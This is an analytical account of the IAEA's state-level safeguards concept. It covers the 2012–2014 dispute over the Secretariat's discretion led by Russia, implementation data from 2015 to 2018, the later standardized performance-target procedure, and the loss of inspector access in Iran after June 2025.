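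The IAEA set limits on the method in both reports. A state evaluation group may not judge whether a government intends to build a weapon. Two countries with the same plants and technical skills should have the same list of paths, even if one has hostile neighbours or politicians who talk openly about wanting a bomb. The IAEA may not include political considerations in the state-specific factors or use the factors to rate or grade states. If it receives credible indications of work related to nuclear weapons in a CSA state, it follows them up and informs the Board, but it does so in response to evidence of activity, without predicting what the government might do.

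A state-level approach gives the IAEA no new legal rights. The IAEA may change how often and how closely it inspects, but only within the limits of the state's safeguards agreement. If a state has not accepted an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may not demand the information or access that such a protocol provides. A state does not have to accept a measure such as remote monitoring merely because it would be useful. The IAEA must consult the state before changing how it carries out measures on the state's territory.

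The IAEA still relies mainly on nuclear material accountancy, which checks a state's records against its actual stock, to conclude that the state has not diverted declared material. It may make fewer visits, but it may not replace measurements of declared material with a favourable opinion of the state. Satellite images and trade data can help it look for a hidden plant, but they cannot show that every fuel assembly is still in the storage pond.

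Amano also told the Board that the aim was to make the best use of inspections within each state, "not to shift verification effort from one group of States to another". This is harder to guarantee than the other limits because inspectors are in short supply, and any days the IAEA saved in one country could be used in another.

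## The dispute over discretion, 2012 to 2014

Amano gave the Board these assurances after two years of argument. The IAEA first used the term "state-level concept" in its Safeguards Implementation Report for 2004, and no government seriously challenged the idea until the Board met in June 2012. Russia then became its most prominent critic. It argued that inspections under the new method would depend on the Secretariat's judgment, and that governments had no guarantee that politics would not influence that judgment.

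### Why the objections came so late

By 2012 member states had endorsed the underlying practice more than once. In 2001 the General Conference welcomed safeguards findings that the IAEA had based on all the information available to it. The parties to the NPT, at their 2010 review conference, welcomed state-level approaches and the resulting "information-driven" system. Noah Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* traces this history and draws on interviews with former IAEA officials and diplomats to explain why attitudes changed.

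The IAEA was partly to blame for the dispute. In a 2010 speech Herman Nackaerts, then head of the Department of Safeguards, called for an approach that made better use of all the information the agency held. Mayhew thinks he probably wanted to draw attention to an existing practice, but delegations took it for a new one. The IAEA's annual report for 2010 described the concept vaguely, while the report for 2011, which the Board discussed in June 2012, gave operational details such as state-specific factors and state evaluation groups. Many missions in Vienna are small and rotate their staff, so a diplomat with several other subjects to cover may never have absorbed the earlier documents.

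The phrase "information-driven safeguards" also backfired. The IAEA's technical advisory group had chosen it over "risk-informed", a common term in nuclear safety, because it feared that governments would take "risk" to mean a subjective judgment about them. Some governments instead took "information" to mean foreign intelligence, and the IAEA dropped the phrase after 2011. These governments had a recent example in the case against Syria, much of which came from American intelligence. The Board had found in June 2011 that Syria was violating its safeguards agreement. Some delegations had not known that the IAEA used such material, or disliked that it did.

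Mark Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, offers reasons for Russia's objections that are specific to the country. In July 2012 President Vladimir Putin told his ambassadors to defend Russian interests more vigorously, and mentioned Libya, Syria and Iran's nuclear programme. Russian diplomats also knew that senior staff who had guided the development of safeguards came from laboratories and agencies linked to the US government. This fitted a Russian narrative that the West had pushed the country aside after the Cold War. The Board had already clashed over the concept in June, so Putin's speech cannot have started the dispute, but it may help explain how hard Russia pressed its objections from that autumn.

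Russia had little at stake in its own plants because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it has no CSA. It had also supported the earlier efforts to strengthen safeguards. For both reasons, Laura Rockwood found its opposition particularly surprising in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Rockwood, who defended the concept, had been a section head in the IAEA's legal office until November 2013. Hibbs was more sympathetic to Russia and said it had raised good questions that the IAEA had to answer. Participants told him that Russia had been constructive at technical meetings, although Western observers thought it too aggressive at a symposium in October 2014.

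### From a request to a resolution

The dispute reached the General Conference in September 2012. Mayhew, quoting the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2012), reports that on 18 September the Russian delegation accused the Secretariat of a "selective approach" to the conference's resolutions and of taking decisions "behind closed doors". The conference asked the Director General to report to the Board on the state-level concept.

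Amano's first report, an 11-page document issued in August 2013, made matters worse. Some delegates said they had never seen terms such as "state-specific factors" before. People who attended the Board meeting that September told Mayhew that one senior official explained how the concept differed from integrated safeguards, while another said the two were the same. Mayhew and Rockwood both call the reaction "vitriolic", although Rockwood adds that many Board members supported the report. The Board took note of the report and of Amano's promise of a supplement. A committee of the General Conference resumed the debate on 17 September, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2013). Three days later the conference noted that the supplement would go to the Board "for consideration and action" and stressed that safeguards should not discriminate.

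Russia was not alone, but other critics did not all want what it wanted. Published accounts rarely name them. According to Mayhew and Hibbs, governments asked:

- how the concept differed from integrated safeguards, and whether it covered states with nuclear weapons;
- whether the IAEA would use it as a back door to the powers of an AP in states that had not accepted one;
- whether the agency could collect, manage and check so much information;
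- whether its long investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it meant to use everywhere;
- why it had consulted some members about the concept but, as some believed, not others.

The Secretariat could answer most of these questions by explaining itself, and it spent the next year doing so. In November 2013 it sent members a list of eight areas of concern and invited comments. Seventeen governments and the European Union replied in writing, including Canada, Germany, Japan, four of the five nuclear-weapon states, Iran, Cuba, Brazil, South Africa and India, which is outside the NPT. A reply did not necessarily mean opposition, since according to Hibbs the United States and other Western states had publicly backed the IAEA's efforts without reservation.

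Between January and July 2014 the Secretariat held the six technical meetings, most of them with 90 to 100 representatives, and 17 private meetings with individual governments. It had planned to publish the supplement in time for the June Board meeting but postponed it to September to allow more discussion. The supplement, dated 13 August, ran to 61 pages. As members had asked, it explained how the concept would apply to the nuclear-weapon states and to the three countries with item-specific agreements. Mayhew reports that even some of the more vocal critics received it well, and he credits the consultations. In a later General Assembly debate, one delegation welcomed the Board's decision to take note of the supplement and said the concept would help the IAEA concentrate on areas of greater significance.

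The General Conference adopted its own response, resolution GC(58)/RES/14, on 26 September 2014. IAEA records show that its committee was still discussing the subject that day. The resolution repeats Amano's assurance that the concept would not create new rights or obligations or change the interpretation of existing ones. It also contains a stronger commitment on consultation, which Russia valued.

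### Russia's case for predictable rules

Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the Board, set out the case in full at the October symposium in Vienna (*Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2014). He began with the uniform system of the 1970s and 1980s, in which a country's alliances and political system had no bearing on inspections, and concluded that it was "by nature resistant to political or other extraneous considerations".

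Berdennikov warned that under the state-level concept the IAEA could become a means of putting political pressure on some countries and rewarding others for loyalty. But he accepted that safeguards had to adapt, acknowledged that the concept might save scarce resources, and called the 2014 report "a good working basis". He wanted protective mechanisms built into the new system and did not propose a return to the old rules.

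The IAEA replied that it would use uniform processes for all states with the same type of agreement. Equal treatment now means the same analysis, and two countries with identical power reactors may receive different checks. This kind of equal treatment is harder for a government to confirm. Arvia, the invented country with the hot cells, received 28 person-days of inspection a year, while Belmar received 18. If Arvia complained, the Secretariat could point to the hot cells but could not show Arvia its analysis of Belmar, because the IAEA discusses each state-level approach only with the country concerned, and only in part.

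But Berdennikov overstated the contrast. The agreed number of inspection days at each plant was confidential under the old system too, so governments could not check one another's treatment then either. The 1971 model agreement also allowed for some differences between countries. The old rules did provide a common list of checks, and any departure from it needed a reason.

Berdennikov welcomed several of Amano's assurances, including the promise not to shift effort between groups of states. He also approved of excluding weapon construction from acquisition path analysis, because this would keep the Secretariat from accidentally spreading knowledge of how to make weapons.

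The promise of no new obligations is fairly secure, because a government will notice if inspectors demand access that the agreement does not provide, and it can refuse. The promise that officials will be unbiased is much harder to check, because a biased decision and an unbiased one may produce the same inspection schedule.

### Which factors are objective

The IAEA maintained that all six state-specific factors were objective. Governments disputed four of them.

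| Factor | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| (ii) Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Berdennikov: the wording is so vague that almost anything could count as a related capability | IAEA: only capabilities within the scope of the state's agreement count, such as the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel |
| (iii) The state's accounting system | Some states: developing countries are the least likely to have an advanced system, so they would be at a disadvantage | Mayhew: the IAEA helps states improve their systems, and the factor is not a minimum standard they must meet |
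| (v) Cooperation with the IAEA | Berdennikov: it rests on the Secretariat's opinion. Several other states: it is hard to measure and could turn into a judgment about intentions | IAEA: agreements require cooperation and set time limits for reports. Mayhew: dates can show whether a state met them |
| (vi) The IAEA's experience in the state | Berdennikov: it also rests on the Secretariat's opinion | IAEA: it covers facts such as power cuts, late shipments of samples and unresolved anomalies |

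Berdennikov also complained that the list was incomplete, although the IAEA had called it exhaustive. The list is exhaustive in that the Secretariat may not add a seventh factor. But its report introduces the contents of the second factor with the words "may include, for example", so the Secretariat can add a new consideration under an existing factor without asking the Board. It could, for instance, count research on lasers as a related capability, because lasers can be used to enrich uranium. Berdennikov wanted a complete and objective list that nobody could change without the Board's approval.

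A closed list could leave out relevant capabilities. Before 1991, Iraq secretly pursued several enrichment methods, including lasers and a chemical process. If the Board had approved a list without one of these methods, analysts would have had to ignore that method until 35 governments agreed to amend the list. The Secretariat has good reason to keep the factor's contents open, but Berdennikov was right that doing so leaves it discretion.

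The reply on cooperation is stronger. Anyone with the records can establish whether a report arrived on time, whether inspectors received visas and whether a plant let them take samples. But the IAEA also lists the state's responsiveness to anomalies and questions. If two governments each answer a question within ten days, the Secretariat may accept one explanation and find the other inadequate, and the difference lies in how officials assess the answers. The sixth factor raises the same difficulty because it includes the number and type of unresolved anomalies, and the Secretariat decides when an anomaly is resolved. Mayhew concedes that this factor is "more qualitative" than the others. The 2014 report therefore answered the objection for late reports and refused visas, but not for disputed explanations.

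Russia's list did not include the complaint about accounting systems, which came from other governments. One state that was about to enter integrated safeguards feared that a weak accounting system might keep it from receiving the broader conclusion. Mayhew explains that the factor affects only how the IAEA plans its work. He allows one theoretical exception, that the IAEA might be unable to renew the conclusion in a year when it lacked the resources to make up for a poor system. He thinks a lasting disadvantage is unlikely because the agency would want to help. Even so, a country with poor records should expect more checks than one with good records, and the IAEA could not promise otherwise without abandoning the factor.

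Berdennikov did not challenge the first factor, which covers the type of agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the state. Yet the broader conclusion, which falls under that factor, affects inspection days more than late reports or visas do, and it depends on the same officials' judgment that they have no unanswered questions. Governments may have been less worried about it because any CSA state could seek it by accepting an AP and it usually led to fewer inspections.

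### Information from other governments

Berdennikov put information first among the matters that still needed work. Under the 2014 report, the Secretariat may use information about a state from third parties, including other governments, organisations and private individuals. He thought the report provided no mechanism to guarantee that this information was accurate or authentic, so members had to trust the Secretariat's choice. He warned that hostile governments could plant false allegations, and that intelligence services could pass the IAEA unconfirmed claims and use its inspectors to check them, which would turn the Department of Safeguards into "their branch".

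He asked for strict rules under which the IAEA would use third-party information only if the supplier had provided it officially and openly. The IAEA would have to disclose the origin of any information it had not obtained through its own inspections and be ready to defend that information in an open discussion at the Board. An accused state would have the right to defend itself publicly.

The IAEA replied that it already examined such information critically. Staff check the credibility of the source and the technical details, and always begin any follow-up by contacting the state concerned. The agency said this resolves the question in most cases. Mayhew adds that the IAEA can act on an allegation only if it concerns a specific place that inspectors can visit, and that an allegation does not prove a violation. His main example is the falsified information that the United States used to justify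 the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the IAEA quickly found was "not authentic". The episode also supports Berdennikov, since it shows that false nuclear allegations reach the agency and that powerful governments may rely on them.

Russia had also given the IAEA information about other states. Hibbs reports that in the early 1990s it disclosed information about nuclear weapons work in apartheid-era South Africa. In 2002 it gave the IAEA information that supported the agency's doubts about false American claims that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. The agency's Statute also encourages members to supply information they think would be helpful.

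The IAEA's point that third-party information makes up a very small share of what it receives is only limited reassurance, because a small amount of information can change where inspectors look. The hundreds of thousands of accounting entries it receives each year mostly confirm what inspectors already know, but a single satellite image can lead them to a building they had never considered. In the Syrian case, information from one government mattered a great deal.

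Berdennikov's remedy would do little harm with some kinds of information and more with others. The IAEA can safely name a scientific journal or a commercial satellite company. But a government that has to reveal how it learned of a hidden plant may decide to say nothing, and an engineer who works there could be in danger if the IAEA accepted only open testimony. The rule would therefore protect states from false accusations, but it would also suppress some true ones. The IAEA could have compromised by promising to tell the accused government the substance of a claim while protecting the source. Its practice of asking the state for clarification is a step in this direction, but the report gives states no right to know everything that the Secretariat holds against them.

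The 2014 report thus gave a reasonable answer to the fear that the IAEA would draw conclusions from untested allegations. It did little to help a government that wants to know who accused it, or that faces extra visits and questions because of a claim that later proves false. Other delegations seem to have pressed the subject less than Russia. Only nine delegations spoke at the technical meeting on information in April 2014, compared with 16 to 23 at the other four meetings for which the IAEA published figures. Some may have preferred to discuss it in private. According to its Permanent Mission to the UN, Russia has continued to demand that the IAEA rely only on information it will defend in open debate.

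### States without an Additional Protocol

A state without an AP can answer every question about hidden activities and still not receive the broader conclusion. Berdennikov feared that the Secretariat could keep raising new questions and use each as a reason for more intensive checks. To prevent an "endless quest", he wanted the Secretariat to first ask the state for clarification. If the Secretariat was not satisfied with the answer, it would report its findings and its discussions with the state to the Board, which would decide what to do.

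Amano's promise not to use the concept as a substitute for an AP or go beyond the state's existing agreement covered part of this concern. The report also said that the Secretariat would approach the state first. But the report set no time limit for the process and did not define when an unanswered question had to go to the Board, so Russia's objection remained in this respect.

Russia's remedy would send every unsatisfactory explanation, however technical, to the Board, whose member governments may include rivals or allies of the state in question. This would give them more opportunities to apply the political pressure that Russia wanted to avoid. A fixed deadline might also help a state that was hiding something, because it could delay its answers until time ran out.

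Berdennikov accepted that the IAEA may assess signs of undeclared activities in a state without an AP. *The New IAEA State Level Safeguards Approach Report*, an Arms Control Law blog post published after Amano's first report, makes the more radical objection that a CSA does not give the agency full authority to check whether a state's declarations are complete. It asks why the IAEA, if it had held this power since the 1970s, left it unused for decades and then needed the AP. On this view, the AP created the power, and only for the states that accepted it. The post calls the IAEA's account "revisionist" and says the account serves to subject countries such as Iran to scrutiny they never agreed to.

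Rockwood answers that a CSA gives the IAEA the duty to verify completeness but few tools beyond the special inspection, and that the AP supplies the missing tools. Similarly, a tax office may have a duty to check that people report all their income but need a new law before it can see their bank records. Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist whom Mayhew interviewed, attributes the gap to the structure of the agreement, whose first part states the general duty and whose second part contains procedures inherited from an older system of inspecting individual plants.

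Some governments took the narrower position that the IAEA could follow up signs of undeclared work that came to its attention but could not go looking for them. Rockwood replied that an agency that does not look is unlikely to find anything. She recalled a joke Blix told the Board about a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. She also used the example of Iraq to answer the argument that nobody can prove the absence of hidden activities. In 2003 the IAEA said it could give no absolute guarantee, but it had looked for signs of a revived weapons programme and found none, and its conclusion turned out to be correct.

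The agreement's reference to "all" nuclear material supports Rockwood's position, as does its drafting history. The General Conference also took her side, noting in a recital of resolution GC(58)/RES/14 that the IAEA should implement CSAs so as to verify that declarations are correct and complete. The conference adopted the resolution by consensus, so Russia did not oppose this wording, and its position therefore differs from the blog's.

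The blog post also objects to acquisition path analysis. Amano's first report gave the example of a state that, much like Belmar, has only a reactor and could divert spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a hidden plant. The post calls this a "generalized assumptive suspicion" of every country without nuclear weapons. It predicts that the IAEA will reduce its attention to "good states" and concentrate on a subjective list of suspects. The same author's *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), posted on Arms Control Law after the supplement came out, repeats the criticism almost word for word.

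The two complaints are in tension. Path analysis applies to every CSA state, including those the IAEA considers blameless, so it does not single out suspects. The suspicion is not new either, because the Safeguards Criteria rested on a similar premise. The claim about two classes of states is stronger. The IAEA reduces inspections mainly in countries with the broader conclusion, which requires an AP, and the AP is supposed to be voluntary. One reader of the post, commenting as "Irani", pointed out that the IAEA's reports on Iran made its conclusions about undeclared material depend on the AP. Defenders of the IAEA can reply that a state that gives less information should expect less confidence in return. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it also means that refusing the AP puts a state at a disadvantage.

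Rockwood thought the legal challenge was more dangerous than the dispute over the concept. If governments accepted the legal argument, a state with only a CSA could prevent the IAEA from investigating signs of hidden activities, and inspectors would return to checking only what states declared, as they had in Iraq before 1991.

### Consultation and control

Russia's clearest gain was on consultation. Berdennikov said the supplement had left states worried that the Secretariat would merely brief them about the measures it had chosen. Paragraph 25 of the resolution requires "close consultation and coordination" with the state in developing and carrying out its approach. It also requires the state's agreement on practical arrangements for any measures in the field that are not already in place. The supplement had described such agreement only as normal practice.

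This gives a government influence over what happens on its territory. It can negotiate where the IAEA installs a camera, how a plant sends in its data, or how inspectors on an unannounced visit get through the gate. The Secretariat does not need the government's agreement to list acquisition paths, rank objectives or analyse satellite images in Vienna. It therefore keeps its discretion over priorities, although a state that refuses a particular arrangement may force it to pursue them another way.

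Russia also wanted the Board and the General Conference to control the concept itself. Berdennikov conceded that the Board authorises the Director General to implement each agreement, but he argued that nothing prevents the member states from setting the main rules for implementation. He thought such rules mattered more once the IAEA began to tailor safeguards to each country. Amano later described a traditional division of labour in which the IAEA does the technical work and member states make any policy decisions they consider necessary. The two views conflict over whether the choice between uniform and differentiated inspections is technical or political.

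The Board never settled the dispute. It took note of the 2013 and 2014 reports, which Mayhew says usually amounts to approval in the IAEA, while Rockwood calls it a neutral acknowledgement that the Board has received the information. In 2002, when the Board took note of the plan for integrated safeguards, it also asked the Director General to proceed with it. Supporters of the state-level concept could therefore claim an explicit mandate for differentiated inspections in states with the broader conclusion, but their mandate for extending the method to other states was weaker.

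The conference left the Secretariat in charge but asked it to keep the Board informed. It welcomed the Secretariat's plan to issue periodic updates and requested a report from the Director General in 2015. It also noted that the IAEA would concentrate for the time being on updating the approaches for the 53 states already under integrated safeguards, which Berdennikov called "a reasonable starting point". Russia expected the 2015 report to include a substantial chapter on how the concept had worked in those states.

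## The approach in use, 2015 to 2026

The IAEA first rewrote the state-level approaches for the 53 states under integrated safeguards, using the new method, and finished in 2016, according to Valery Bytchkov and Jill Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and American experts. It was also writing approaches for other states. By the end of 2018, 130 CSA states had one, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). A year later the total was 132, including one nuclear-weapon state, Britain. The number hardly changed after that, and at the end of 2022, 133 CSA states had an approach.

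### What the count includes

The 130 approaches of 2018 were far from equal in importance.

| Group of CSA states | States with an approach, end of 2018 | Of these, states with a small quantities protocol |
|---|---|---|
| AP and broader conclusion | 67 | 17 |
| AP, without the broader conclusion | 35 | 24 |
| No AP | 28 | 28 |

More than half of these states (69) had a small quantities protocol, so inspectors had little or nothing to visit there. Of the 28 states without an AP, 25 still had the original 1974 version of that protocol, which suspends the agency's right to verify anything in the country. The IAEA has since stopped drawing safeguards conclusions about states that keep the 1974 text. A state-level approach for such a country can include little beyond desk work in Vienna.

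Some states with much larger nuclear programmes had no state-level approach. In 2018 the IAEA spent an estimated €3.7 million on safeguards in Brazil, €3.2 million in Argentina and €17.0 million in Iran. Brazil and Argentina had not accepted an Additional Protocol, and Iran was applying one only provisionally. The IAEA still inspected declared plants in these countries mainly according to the Safeguards Criteria. State-level approaches therefore spread first among states that had already accepted the most scrutiny or had almost nothing to inspect.

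### Whether effort fell

In 2014 the IAEA expected the new approaches to need fewer inspections than its earlier plans for integrated safeguards. In July 2018 Amano sent the Board a report, GOV/2018/20, on experience and lessons from the states under integrated safeguards. In 2019 the agency started a project to make path analyses and state-level approaches more consistent from one state to another.

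The agency's figures for those years do not show a fall in field effort. The figures are in calendar days, which include inspectors' travel and rest.

| Group of CSA states with an AP | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 6,963.5 | 8,039 | 8,875 |
| Broader conclusion, but integrated safeguards not yet in use | 784.5 | 620.5 | 27 |
| Without the broader conclusion | 287.5 | 2,198 | 2,215 |

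The jump in the last row came mostly from Iran, which joined that group in January 2016 when it began to apply its AP. The first row also grew because 14 more states came under integrated safeguards. Adding the three rows together and subtracting Iran's 1,867 days in 2018 removes both effects. The total then rises from about 8,036 days to 9,250, or 15%. The nuclear material in these states grew by at most 12% over the same period, so inspectors spent slightly more time in the field per unit of material.

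Part of this increase may have been travel. In 2018 the 8,875 calendar days in states under integrated safeguards included only 4,330 person-days of inspection. The rest went to travel, rest days, complementary access and visits to check the design of plants. A schedule with more short, unpredictable visits could raise the number of calendar days without increasing the time inspectors spend inside plants. The figures also do not include how many days the old plans would have required for the same plants, so the new approaches may still have slowed the growth.

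Spending shows a similar pattern. The IAEA estimates how much it spends on each state from its regular budget, which is funded by members' mandatory contributions. For 2018, the estimates for the 67 states under integrated safeguards total about €78 million, or 56% of all regular-budget spending on safeguards. In 2014, the 53 states then under integrated safeguards accounted for about 50%. In both years the group held roughly three-quarters of the material under safeguards. Any resources that the new approaches freed for use in other countries were not enough to reduce the group's share of spending.

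### Where the days went in 2018

The 2018 report also gives figures for individual states, so readers can compare Japan, Germany and Canada with Iran and with their own positions in the 1990s.

| State | Facilities | Inspections | Person-days of inspection | Calendar days in the field | Estimated cost, regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 125 | 311 | 1,375 | 2,850.5 | €18.6 million |
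| Iran | 21 | 385 | 989 | 1,867 | €17.0 million |
| Canada | 34 | 240 | 837 | 1,514.5 | €12.4 million |
| Germany | 67 | 182 | 346 | 683 | €6.8 million |
| South Korea | 46 | 69 | 230 | 561.5 | €4.9 million |
| Ukraine | 38 | 57 | 202 | 398 | €4.1 million |

In 2018, safeguards in Japan, Canada and Germany cost an estimated €37.8 million, or 27% of regular spending on safeguards. In January 1995 the IAEA had put their share at about 46%. The two figures may have been calculated differently. The 2018 estimates leave 11% of spending unassigned to any state, but even without that part the three countries' share would be 31%, far below the earlier figure. The amount of money did not fall in the same way, since 46% of the 1994 budget was about $31.6 million. Adjusted for inflation, spending on the three countries had probably dropped, but much of the change in their share came from growth in spending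 elsewhere.

They still accounted for 37% of the calendar days that the IAEA spent in the field in 2018, and Japan remained the most expensive country to inspect. Even with plans tailored to each state, inspection effort still depended on the plants themselves. Canada and Germany both had a CSA, an AP, the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards, yet inspectors used about 25 person-days per facility in Canada and five in Germany. Canada's reactors refuel while running, so they took a lot of effort to inspect under the uniform rules too.

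The reduction is clearest at ordinary power stations. In states under integrated safeguards, inspectors used 1,179 person-days at 219 power reactors, or 5.4 per reactor, compared with the 10 to 15 that the IAEA normally agreed in the earlier period. They did not inspect 45 of the reactors that year, though some of these may already have closed. The five enrichment plants in these states averaged 67 person-days each.

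The savings did not last everywhere. Australia's safeguards officials had expected integrated safeguards to cut inspection effort in their country from 18 person-days a year to 10. In 2018 it was 19, with five facilities under safeguards, though this is only one year's figure and Australia's nuclear sites had changed since 2001.

Iran's inspection load had a different origin. Since January 2016, the IAEA had been monitoring Iran's commitments under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 this monitoring took 1,187 calendar days and €5.1 million of voluntary contributions, in addition to the €17.0 million in the table. If Iran's total of 1,867 calendar days includes those 1,187, ordinary safeguards took about 680. That is close to Germany's total, but Iran had a third as many facilities.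 Iran belonged to a group of states with three enrichment plants, where inspectors used 201 person-days per plant, three times the average for enrichment plants under integrated safeguards.

Iran had no state-level approach. The Safeguards Criteria, Iran's enrichment plants and a separate political agreement explain the number of visits, so its position near the top of the table does not show that the state-level method directs inspectors to the countries that cause most concern.

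### What outsiders could not check

The 2018 report went to Board members under restricted distribution, while the public received only the yearly statement of conclusions with some background. Even the full tables show only how many inspections took place, such as 311 in Japan, and not which technical objectives those inspections served or whether they met them.

Bytchkov and Cooley considered this the central weakness. Their criticism carries some weight because neither opposes the concept. They called the work up to the end of 2019 "laudable and encouraging", and Cooley had earlier written a paper on how to use the state-specific factors. They made three complaints about secrecy:

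- a state-level approach is an internal document that nobody outside the Secretariat can read, including the government it concerns;
- no independent body has assessed whether the approaches are effective or efficient;
- the yearly report to the Board has too little detail for members to judge whether the IAEA met its objectives, or whether each state met its obligations.

They were also concerned about the quality of the Secretariat's work. Path analysis results depended on each state evaluation group's opinion of what the country could build and how fast. Objectives tailored closely to one state might be less objective than common ones, because nobody could compare them. It was unclear how the groups assessed the state-specific factors and how those factors affected a plan. Some critics doubted that the groups reviewed information thoroughly enough, and senior safeguards officials had acknowledged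 these doubts in a conference paper. The agency had since updated its template for state evaluation reports to require groups to record how they had used the state-specific factors, whether the path analysis was still valid and how well they had carried out the planned checks.

Officials in Belmar, the invented country with two power reactors and no hot cells, might want to know why inspectors come as often as they do. They can discuss the practical arrangements for each visit, but they cannot see the list of paths, the estimate of 40 months for a hidden reprocessing plant or the priority the group gave it. If the group had mistakenly assumed that a university laboratory in Belmar had hot cells, Belmar could not correct the error unless inspectors happened to ask about the laboratory.

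The IAEA keeps this information secret because a government that knew which paths received the least attention would know which one to use, and because an approach may contain information from other states. Bytchkov and Cooley accepted that transparency has to be balanced against confidentiality. They mainly proposed more reporting to the Board on methods and results, and they wanted the Secretariat to report while it was still developing its methods rather than present "a fait accompli". Confidentiality is a weaker argument against review by a small panel, which could read the documents without publishing any state's priorities. The agency's technical advisory group already advises on internal guidance, but the Department of Safeguards' own staff peer-review the annual plans and evaluation reports.

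### Performance targets and standard times

The project that began in 2019 dealt with several of the complaints about quality. The Secretariat completed it in 2023 and finalised a new internal procedure in 2024. The IAEA explained to the General Conference in August 2025 that the procedure applies to states with the broader conclusion and changes the method in three places.

The first change standardized time estimates. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the Secretariat define a model hidden plant, with a standard time for processing one significant quantity and a list of the industry, equipment and knowledge a country would need to build it. Two groups looking at similar countries now start from the same plant, where previously one might have guessed three years and the other five. But an error in the model affects every state. If real engineers could build the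 plant in half the standard time, the IAEA would overestimate the length of that path for every state, and comparing the state-level approaches with each other would not reveal the error.

Groups then sort the paths by length into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). Arvia, the invented country that could have plutonium metal in nine months, has a near-term path. Belmar's path of 40 months is medium term. An error of a few months in an estimate has no effect unless it moves the path into another category.

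The second change is the path coverage goal, which sets how well the IAEA's checks should cover a whole path. Goals are higher for short paths and for paths that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. The same departmental standards apply to every state, so states with similar paths should receive similar goals.

The third is the performance target for each step on a path. Suppose the coverage goal for Arvia's path is a 75% probability of detection. The independent 50% chances of detection at the power reactors and the hot cells in the earlier example would meet it. If new cameras raised the chance at the reactors to 60%, a 37.5% chance at the hot cells would be enough, because the chance of detecting nothing at either would still be 25%. Targets let the group move effort to the cheaper check without lowering the protection along the path.

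Hidden steps are harder to fit into this scheme. The IAEA covers them with complementary access and work at headquarters, and some targets set how often analysts must reassess whether a state could enrich uranium, build reactors or reprocess fuel. A group can show that it made the reassessment on time, but no one can test whether the reassessment would have revealed a hidden plant.

By mid-2025 the agency had applied the new procedure to 45 states, 30 of them by the end of 2023. For comparison, 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. The agency still had to adapt the procedure for states without the broader conclusion and for those without an AP, where the dispute over discretion has been sharpest.

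The IAEA described the results as "consistent, well documented, and reproducible". The effect on the number of visits was small. Almost every state could expect the same number of field activities each year or fewer, and only a few needed a limited increase to meet the targets. The agency added that this fitted the need to stay within its existing resources. The earlier approaches may already have been close to what a consistent method would require, or officials may have set the goals at a level the budget could support. Member states cannot tell which explanation is right because the goals are internal. If the goals are based on the danger, missing them is a reason to ask for more money, whereas the agency will meet budget-based goals in most years and learn little from doing so.

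The Secretariat held informal consultations about the procedure with 25 Board members and other interested governments. It therefore answered some of Bytchkov and Cooley's requests, especially those for performance targets and comparable analyses. It did not announce an outside assessment, and it kept the approaches internal.

### Iran after June 2025

In 2018 IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities more than once a day on average. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021, and in 2025 the IAEA lost access to the sites it most needed to inspect.

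On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not meeting its safeguards obligations, after a long investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities a day later (24 часа, *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*), and the United States also attacked them. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council was satisfied that certain conditions had been met. On 12 July Rafael Grossi, Director General since December 2019, wrote to Iran's foreign minister that they urgently needed to agree on practical arrangements for meeting the safeguards agreement, according to an IAEA (2025) report to the Board.

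Iran and the IAEA disagreed about whether war had changed Iran's obligations. Iran argued that threats and acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi told the Board in September that safeguards continued to apply in Iran "as in every other country" with a CSA, but that he was ready to consider Iran's concerns as far as the agreement allowed (IAEA, 2025).

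Under his proposals, which the IAEA (2025) set out in a later report, inspections would continue with advance notice at undamaged plants. For the bombed sites, Iran would first send new design information and a special report on its enriched uranium, and the two sides would discuss how inspectors could enter. The IAEA was also prepared to discuss updated safeguards approaches and to adjust how and when it inspected, but it would not accept that Iran could suspend the agreement.

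Iran accepted part of this in practice. The IAEA (2025) reported that by 19 November inspectors had returned to most of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. According to a later confidential report described in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once since June 2025, except a power plant under construction at Karun.

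The missing uranium matters far more than those facilities. The agency attributes to Iran 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, but by September 2026 inspectors had not verified it for about fifteen months, and the agency could not establish where it was.

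Any path analysis would rank this uranium first, because Iran has already done most of the enrichment that a weapon requires. The available inspection days went instead to the undamaged plants, where Iran let inspectors in. These visits were useful, but where they took place depended on Iran's permission and very little on the agency's ranking of the dangers.

The state-specific factors do not solve this problem. Poor cooperation normally leads to extra checks, but here those would be visits to the bombed sites, which Iran refuses to allow. Satellite images can show vehicles at a tunnel entrance but not how much uranium is inside. The agency's experience with North Korea, where it has carried out no verification since April 2009, suggests that remote work can achieve little. In 2018 it spent about €1.5 million on North Korea, partly on more frequent satellite images and on preparing to return.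 It made no field visits that year and could not confirm whether the country's plants were operating.

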